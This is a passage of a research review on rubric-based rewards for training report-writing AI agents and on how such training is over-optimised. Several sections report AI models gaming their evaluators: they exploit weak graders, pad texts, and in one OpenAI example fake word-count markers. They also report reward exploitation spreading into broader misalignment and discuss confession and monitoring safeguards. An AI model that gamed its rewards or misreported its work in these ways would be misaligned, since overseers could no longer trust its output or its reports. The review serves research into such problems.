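Comparing two reports takes an expert less effort than writing a rubric. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used such comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. They generated pairs of reports for 5,651 research requests, and at least three of their 16 experts chose the better report in each pair.

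The model proposes several rubrics for a request, and a grader uses each one to score two reports that experts have compared. A rubric gets +1 if the experts' preferred report scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. A second language model adds a smaller score for the rubric's coherence and coverage, and a rubric in the wrong format loses a point. GRPO then reinforces the better rubrics. This uses the experts' choices to train a model that can write rubrics for requests they never saw.

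On pairs held back for testing, Lv and colleagues measured how often each method picked the report that the experts preferred.

| Method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all requests | 48.8% |
| Direct scores from GPT-5 | 60.3% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-30B trained on the preferences | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, and rubrics written by GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-5's direct scores. Lv and colleagues had kept the two best candidates for each request, so both reports in a pair were good, whereas the altered medical answers in Gunjal and colleagues' test contained planted faults. When the reports were this close in quality, writing out criteria did little by itself, and most of the gain came from learning which criteria matched human choices.

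Two experts agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the test compares a method with a panel's majority vote, which is less erratic than a single expert's judgment.

Lv and colleagues then trained a research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, with different rubrics as the reward. It scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench without this training, 42.9 with general rubrics, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned ones. The gain from the learned rubrics is large, but the benchmark does not measure whether claims are true, and training on the experts' preferences may not teach accuracy either. The researchers removed reports with obvious factual errors before the experts saw them, so the experts had few chances to choose an accurate report over an inaccurate one.

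#### Deriving criteria from evidence

A request for a report rarely reveals what a good answer should contain, so a model that writes criteria from the request has to guess. In DeepRubric, Zhu and colleagues instead gather the evidence first, decide what a report on it should cover, and then write the request.

The process begins with a topic sampled from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model turns the topic into a broad question, retrieves documents, and proposes narrower questions based on them. It then retrieves documents for each narrower question and keeps only the questions that are answerable from the documents. This produces an evidence tree up to three levels deep, with about 55 questions on average. The questions at the ends of the branches are narrow enough to check.

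The model then works back up the tree, merging the findings into broader summaries, until it can write one natural research request and a rubric for it. The rubric has two kinds of criteria. Factual criteria come with supporting documents, and the report must state what those documents establish. Logical criteria cover comparison, synthesis or reasoning, and have no documents attached.

Finally, a separate model, GPT-5.1, checks that the documents support the criteria and that the request calls for everything the rubric covers. It dropped 7.9% of the results from 9,838 trees, revised 91.5% and left the rest unchanged. The finished rubrics have seven criteria on average, and about 58% of the criteria are factual.

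Zhu et al. and Shao et al. each compared criteria from different sources by training otherwise similar agents on them. The table shows the agents' average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a column because the two studies used different training and benchmarks.

| Source of the criteria | DR Tulu, 500 steps | DeepRubric, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 60.8 |
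| One general instruction | 54.8 | – |
| The request alone | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| The request and a search | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Evidence tree, unrevised | – | 65.6 |
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | – | 67.1 |

Having the writer of the criteria search first helped slightly in one of the two experiments and hurt slightly in the other, so the effect is probably small or depends on the details. The tree did better than both alternatives even before revision. When Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with an open model, the score fell by only 0.1, so the benefit doesn't appear to come from one strong proprietary reviewer.

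The comparison favours the tree because the model wrote each request to fit it, and writing a rubric later means recovering a structure that the tree already contains. Real users' questions don't come with such a structure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their training requests reflect the contents of the document collections, which may differ from what people ask.

### When every draft meets the criteria

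A rubric that separates good drafts from bad ones at the start of training may stop doing so as the policy improves. If every draft of the blood pressure report states the main result, the first criterion adds the same 1.0 ÷ 3.6 to every reward. That constant cancels too, so the criterion no longer affects what the policy learns.

The remaining criteria can then have too much influence. Suppose all four drafts in a group meet every criterion except the price comparison, which only two include. Their rewards of 1.0 and 0.92 become advantages of +1 and −1, the same values they would get if they differed only on the essential criterion. When only one criterion still varies, its weight has no effect, so training pushes as hard for an optional detail as it once did for the main finding.

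A fixed rubric also can't account for new faults. Shao and colleagues showed this by repeatedly training a model on one request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model is given documents to work from. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some responses turned into Python code presented as a way to produce a survey, and the rubric didn't penalize this.

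#### Adding criteria during training

DR Tulu's answer is to let the rubric change along with the policy. The procedure for each request is as follows.

1. Before training, a program searches the web or a collection of papers for the request. A language model reads the results and writes initial criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent does its research and writes a group of reports.
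3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, and proposes up to five new criteria. Some reward a strength or a new finding that only some reports contain, and others penalize a fault.
4. A smaller model gives every report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top, up to a fixed number.

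The writer of the criteria has more information than the author of any one draft, because it can compare all the reports and everything their searches found. If the search for one report finds an important study, the writer can turn it into a criterion for the others. In the survey experiment, the procedure added criteria against irrelevant code, and fewer responses contained such code as training went on.

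DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The changing criteria account for only a small part of this gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average was at most two points lower, although the gap was still widening as training continued. The method also doesn't depend on a strong grader. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and graded against them, 1,000 steps of training still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when OpenAI's models did both.

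#### Replacing only what has stopped working

Ranking criteria by how much their scores vary can discard useful ones. When every report fails a criterion, its scores don't vary, so DR Tulu's program deletes it if it was a later addition, even though it may describe what the policy has yet to learn. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes a criterion only when every draft earns full marks on it.

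| Four drafts' scores on an added criterion | DR Tulu | RARE |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | deletes it | may replace it |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | deletes it | keeps it |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | keeps it if it ranks high enough | keeps it |

RARE generates eight drafts for each request. If all eight get full marks on some criteria, GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of those criteria with new ones based on differences between the drafts that the remaining criteria don't capture. The grader scores the same drafts on the new criteria before the policy learns from them. The number of criteria and the maximum marks stay the same.

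Tian and colleagues tested RARE on scripts for short videos. In one example, all eight drafts of a ghost story included every element requested, so the criterion that checked for those elements no longer distinguished between the drafts. The replacement criterion required the story to explain its supernatural events. One draft kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another fell to zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which explained none of the clues.

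They compared replacements that rewarded a desired quality, penalized an observed flaw, or did some of both. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and GPT-5.4 scored its scripts out of 100 on twelve fixed measures.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| DR Tulu's procedure, as adapted by Tian and colleagues | 70.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
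| RARE, desired qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, both | 74.6 |
| RARE, observed flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria aimed at flaws did best. Tian and colleagues argue that such criteria identify a specific defect without prescribing a fix, which leaves room for different good scripts. These criteria were also the most likely to restore differences between the drafts, doing so in 78% of cases, and took the longest to become useless again.

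GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the criteria and scores may reflect the same biases. A small human test partly addresses this concern. In blind comparisons of 60 pairs, a majority of student raters preferred the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13, with no clear winner in nine. On two other collections of writing tasks, the gains over fixed rubrics were modest, such as 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10.

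DR Tulu's procedure did worse here than fixed rubrics, but this is weak evidence about how well it works for research agents. Much of its value comes from adding newly found facts to the criteria, and the scriptwriters did no research. A rubric shared by all videos of one type also beat individual rubrics, contrary to what Gunjal and Lv and their colleagues found. Ghost stories and comedies may need similar qualities, such as a coherent plot, whereas reports on two drugs need different facts.

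In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a single model to write reports and to choose the criteria for grading them. As an evaluator, the model receives a higher reward when several reports written under its criteria reach similar conclusions. They treat this agreement as a sign that the criteria are stable, and say that it doesn't measure correctness. The reward could therefore favour criteria that lead every report to the same mistake.

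### Criteria that demand work

Changing a rubric doesn't help if the new criteria are as easy to satisfy as the old ones. Shao and colleagues call a criterion "descriptive" if it names a topic the response should cover, and "assertive" if it specifies what the response should say about it. A model can satisfy a descriptive criterion by mentioning the topic in passing or by inventing details.

The blood pressure report shows the difference. Suppose the trial followed 212 people for 12 weeks.

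| | Criterion | A sentence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of work | Mentions the limitations of the evidence | "The evidence has limitations, and more research is needed." |
| Work | States that the trial followed 212 people for 12 weeks, cites it, and explains that it cannot show whether the effect lasts | "The trial followed 212 people for only 12 weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts" (with a citation) |

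The first sentence would fit almost any medical report, and a model can write it without reading any sources. To write the second, the model needs the facts of this trial and has to draw a conclusion from them.

The criterion in the earlier rubric, "states the trial's sample size and cites the trial", falls between the two because it requires a number but doesn't give the correct one. A grader without the correct number or the cited page will accept 500 as readily as 212. Including the correct figure in the criterion solves this problem, but somebody has to find the figure first.

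The best argument for basing criteria on evidence is that such criteria are more often assertive and factually correct. Shao and colleagues had a language model with search classify the criteria. It classed as assertive none of the general criteria, 22% of those written from the request alone, 56% of those written after a search, and 52% of those added during training. The facts were correct 97% of the time in criteria written after a search and 100% of the time in those added during training, compared with 94% in criteria written without a search.

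Zhu and colleagues tested whether such criteria catch false statements. In reports on 750 requests, they replaced three to five facts per report, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. Rubrics from the evidence tree scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics from the request and a search. The reports came from their own trained agent, which may have helped the tree-based rubrics because the agent had learned to include the kind of fact they check. The tree-based rubrics still missed the errors in 46 reports. A seven-item rubric leaves most sentences in a long report unchecked, which is a reason to combine it with a citation score for every claim.

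Unlike vague criteria, criteria that state a specific answer can penalise an accurate report because that answer is out of date. For example, if a criterion gives a figure from an early version of a trial and the agent reports the corrected figure, the report loses marks. A criterion can reduce this risk by accepting any figure that a cited source supports, provided the grader can read the source.

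Facts are easier to rewrite in this way than the qualities that led researchers to itemised grading, such as weighing conflicting studies well. "Discusses the conflict between the studies" is too weak a criterion, but "explains that the studies disagree because one used a higher dose" assumes that the rubric writer has already found the right explanation. One possible compromise is RARE's ghost story criterion, which required an explanation that accounted for the clues, without specifying what the explanation should be, and left the grader to judge whether it worked.

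## The view that no reward is complete and training needs other safeguards

A claim checker can't detect whether a true sentence answers the question, a citation score accepts a false source, and a rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of. Some researchers think such gaps are permanent. They expect any score to fail under enough training, so they rely on limits and checks outside the score. They cite a theorem about reward functions, an older result about pay, and a recurring pattern in experiments.

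### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies, π and π′, the wrong way round:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average reward a policy earns. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

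| True value of each room | Proxy value of each room | Hackable? | Example of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | The attic alone outranks the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | The attic and bedroom together outrank the kitchen |

The robot in the table always cleans the same rooms. If it can act at random, even the proxy in the first row becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0, so it ranks above the first robot on the true reward and below it on the proxy.

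The theorem generalises this. If the available policies contain an open set, a non-constant proxy for a non-constant true reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. In an open set, any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The proof treats average reward as a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each situation. If the two rewards' weights differ enough to rank some pair of policies differently, some small change to a policy raises one sum and lowers the other.

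Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the sets of such policies also contain open sets. But if a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The theorem also assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A text generator with a length limit meets these assumptions if the "situation" is everything written so far. But a language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible partial texts, so the policies it can reach probably don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite policy sets without an open set sometimes allow an unhackable proxy and sometimes don't. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every reward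 for a real report writer is hackable, although it gives little reason to expect an unhackable one.

The definition is also strict. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of just one pair of policies, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward produces a worse policy than the starting one. Developers can check for this by comparing texts generated before and after training.

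### Paying for the measurable part

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses how teachers paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In its model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The worker will put in some effort without a bonus and has no preference between the tasks.

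Suppose a writer will work ten hours for a fixed wage, and an article's value is the hours spent writing multiplied by the hours spent checking.

| Pay | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fixed wage plus a small sum per word | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes the writer work longer, but it also makes an hour of writing pay more than an hour of other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same effort, the best contract in their model has no bonus. They suggest that similar reasoning may explain why a magazine might pay freelancers by the word and its own reporters a fixed wage.

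The result changes when the tasks compete less. If the worker takes no risk, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. With B₁ at 3 and B₂ at 4, the best bonus is 1 when s is 0.5 and −0.6 when s is 0.9. If work on one task makes the other easier, s is negative and the bonus should be higher than 3. Opening more sources may help an agent reason better, whereas adding true filler takes up space that an answer needs. A reward for the first is therefore safer than a reward for the second.

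*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this reasoning to AI early on, noting that it is easier to reward a car for arriving quickly than for accommodating other drivers. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) formalize the argument and prove that some loss of quality is unavoidable if quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, effort is limited, and a fraction of the policy's behavior follows the evaluation while the rest follows the developer's true aims.

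The loss may be small, though. For example, two qualities might matter equally but only one be measured, and each might improve as the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5, the measured quality gets 80% of the effort, and total value is 5% below its maximum. If λ is 0.9, the measured quality gets 99% of the effort, and the loss is 23%. A developer would need to estimate λ by comparing the policy's behavior with and without evaluation.

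Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair may add another way to go wrong, such as passing the wrong search result to a calculator. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality it covers falls toward zero. They assume that each dimension of quality takes separate effort to evaluate, but one reading of a finished report may reveal several kinds of error at once.

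### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. The researchers couldn't afford enough human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored that policy.

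The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It returns to its starting value of 0 when d is about 7.4, and further training leaves the policy worse than it began.

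Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more.

Later work found the same rise and fall with other rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on rubrics for health and finance peaked early and then declined, but refining the rubrics with varied, high-quality responses delayed the decline.

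The most relevant measurements for itemised grading come from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to questions from a different benchmark. On the medical questions, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%.

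A consistently harsh grader would give lower scores throughout, but harshness alone would not make its scores fall as the other grader's rose. The stronger grader could still have a bias that grows as the policy's style changes, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that they became increasingly uniform and template-like.

Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each step, using the same selection for every draft in a group. Meeting any one criterion then doesn't always earn the policy a reward. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

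| Criteria ignored | Medical: best score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the ordinary run's best score was ten points higher than the best dropout run's average late in training. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than changing the reward, although the best score in a noisy series always somewhat overstates performance.

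### Limiting how far training goes

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the policy's gold score was no better with the penalty than without it.

The penalty can also fail altogether. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can earn a huge reward while staying close to the reference model and writing no better. This can happen when the reward's errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference model produces a certain useless text once in a million attempts, and the grader mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. A policy that produces this text 1% of the time gains about 10 points on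 average. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.08, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.004.

Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation with a KL penalty can keep improving true quality when the errors are light-tailed and independent of that quality. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. Capping the reward also prevents the extreme case, and most rubric and citation scores already have a cap. A sum of step bonuses may be uncapped, as it was when the junk steps earned 146 points. But a cap doesn't prevent ordinary hacking. The one-line abstract earned the maximum score of 1.

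How far training should go depends on how much the proxy was able to learn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. If 2pM is 1,000, raising K above about 6.9 doesn't increase the maximum improvement. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons raises that threshold to 13.8 and the maximum improvement by about 41%.

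The model drastically simplifies by treating responses as independent draws from a bell curve, but it closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula applies to rewards learned from comparisons, so it does not provide a budget for a claim checker or a hand-written rubric.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer can instead stop training when an independent score falls. *EvalStop* (Fossaceca, 2026) proposes ending a run after a set number of consecutive declines and keeping the best saved version. In a simulation, simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either stopped 65% of healthy runs or missed more than half of the reward hacking.

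Random variation can also trigger this rule. If true quality is flat and each measurement has independent noise, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three straight declines. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the rule could end a slowly improving run too soon.

Yang and colleagues got the independent score from a stronger grader that cost about twenty times as much as the training grader, so they could afford to use it only at intervals. Another proposed stopping signal, the self-internalization gap, is meant to avoid the need for a second grader.

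People can also read a sample of the texts. Readers found the immigration-law filler that a claim checker had rewarded, and they can catch faults that nobody thought to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, which makes strong incentives less harmful.

Small samples miss rare faults. If 5% of reports contain a particular hack, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 1% contain it, the chance falls to about 40%, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300. The reader also has to recognise the hack, which for an invented citation means looking up the source.

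### Rewarding an honest account

The trained model may know about shortcuts that a reader would miss. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model disclose them. After the model has answered, a message asks it for a report with three parts:

- the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an assessment of whether the answer followed each one
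- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores this "confession" for completeness, accuracy and coverage of the uncertainties. The score affects only the confession's training, and nothing in the confession affects the answer's reward.

Rewarding the confession separately from the draft is important. Suppose a draft that fakes part of the work scores 0.9 and an honest attempt scores 0.6. If admitting the fake cut the draft's score to 0.3, training would favour faking and not admitting it. With separate rewards, the draft still scores 0.9, and the confession scores higher if it admits the fake than if it denies it. Credit for declining to answer works differently, because it changes the score of the answer itself.

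In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had described the sport as requested but had not met the word counts.

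OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to confess its misbehavior, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, scheming and disobeyed instructions. On average, the model disobeyed an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If so, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

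Another experiment used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so their scores rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate during the same training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that will convince a grader.

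This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computation. Confessions also reveal bad behavior without preventing it, since the faked draft keeps its reward. Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model was confused or had not detected its mistake. A model that writes a false date without detecting the error would not confess it, so confessions seem better suited to revealing skipped work than to finding factual errors.

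Training a model to write confessions could also affect its answers, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises this possibility and trains honest reporting into added weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### When cheating spreads

The harm may extend beyond faked texts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to exploit its rewards in production training also began to misbehave in other ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy may learn a general habit of satisfying its evaluator instead of doing the task, and then apply that habit elsewhere.

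*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source training environment, with four or five runs per setting. Learning to exploit the reward increased misalignment on other tests. "Inoculation prompting", the mitigation associated with Anthropic's study, reduced the increase. This prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting, so the model has less reason to treat the exploit as breaking the rules.

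Training in environments that were harder to exploit also reduced misalignment. Another approach used synthetic documents to give the model a belief intended to have the same protective effect. It failed, even though tests suggested the model had adopted the belief. These results support both better rewards and safeguards outside them, but they don't show that a model rewarded for padding reports would become dangerous in other settings.

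### The price of caution and the problem of the second grader

Critics of this view can point out that limiting training gives up real improvements. The stronger grader's medical score rose until about step 240, so stopping at step 100 would have lost part of the gain. Aouad and colleagues likewise show that too small a KL budget prevents achievable improvement. A fixed limit is therefore a poor safeguard when the quality of the proxy is unknown. Monitoring an independent score avoids much of this loss, and a better rubric can make that score peak later.

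A harder objection is that every safeguard that judges quality relies on another proxy. The stronger grader has biases, people overlook faults, and the grader that scores confessions can be wrong. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also applies to a reward for honesty.

Supporters of this view reply that a proxy does less damage when training optimises against it less. Picking the best of 30 saved versions uses an independent grader's scores 30 times, whereas the training grader influences every update. A choice among 30 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.4 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling. This protection weakens if developers adjust their training after every check, because they then start optimising against the independent grader too.

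Confessions don't have this protection, because their grader supplies a training reward at every step. OpenAI's weak-grader experiment suggests that honesty can survive this pressure, but the result depends on lies being harder to sustain than the truth, and a more capable model might find lying easier. For a research agent, a program can check a claim like "I did not open the second source" against the record of the run, but "I weighed the conflicting studies fairly" still needs a grader's judgement.

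## Is a stronger grader enough?

Most of the rewards and safeguards described so far rely at some point on a language model's judgement. A stronger grader should be harder to fool, but it still applies the criteria it receives. If a rubric never penalizes padding, even a perfect grader will give full marks to a padded text. Whether researchers use stronger graders or rewrite the rubrics therefore depends on whether they attribute reward hacking to weak graders or to incomplete criteria.

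In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in the same training runs. They work at Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, so they are not opponents of the method.

### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did two runs that differed only in the grader. One used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same texts against the same rubrics but did not affect training.

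Before training, they compared each grader's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority vote.

| Grader | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly gave credit | Wrongly refused credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

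When the strong grader and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and the strong grader scored about 80. The weak grader scored only a few points lower, with 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, yet it had very different effects in training.

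### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

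| Subject | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader, range over training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the newest gains. With the strong grader, the rate of unanimous rejection did not trend upward.

A rise in the share of new credits that are mistaken doesn't prove hacking by itself. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so the grader will always credit some new criteria by mistake. As the policy has less left to learn, it earns fewer new credits correctly, so mistakes make up a larger share even if they are no more common. The scores help rule this out as the whole explanation. In the medical run, the weak grader's reward kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell slightly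 to 0.36 by step 450.

Results on HealthBench, which has its own questions and rubrics, were similar. With the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak grader therefore helped at first, but the later decline erased about a fifth of the gain.

Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

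### How the graders went wrong

Across the four runs, the training grader gave credit in 53,447 verdicts where every panel member refused it. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below use the invented blood pressure trial from earlier, which followed 212 people for 12 weeks.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that the grader wrongly accepts |
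|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | States how many people the trial followed and for how long | "The trial followed 212 people." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains that the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts | "The trial ran for 12 weeks." |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | States the average fall in blood pressure compared with placebo | "Patients' blood pressure fell during the trial." |

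The grader's instructions already required it to refuse credit when a text missed any part of a criterion, so repeating that instruction seems unlikely to help much. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate items is more promising, because a third of the mistakes involved a text that met one of two joined requirements and missed the other.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The strong grader seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Exploitation did not grow in its runs, though it might in a longer run.

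### A warning that needs no panel

Asking three leading models about every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. The self-internalization gap instead compares the policy with itself. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They measure how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log probability per token.
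3. They measure how probable the same policy finds the same answer without the rubric.
4. They subtract the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3 and average the results.

If an answer has an average log probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. When the gap stops closing, training is no longer moving the policy closer to answers that follow the rubric.

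In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). It peaked within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of the run, even when the panel's score had already begun to fall. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak. The difference is small, but measuring the gap requires no outside grader.

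The method works only if the model's answers stay good when it can see the rubric, and the panel confirmed that they did. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, no checkpoint of the policy trained with the weak grader scored above 0.38. Many criteria state facts the answer should contain, so the rubric reveals much of the answer.

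The gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric ignores. In both runs with the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but by then judges who couldn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### High marks for a worse answer

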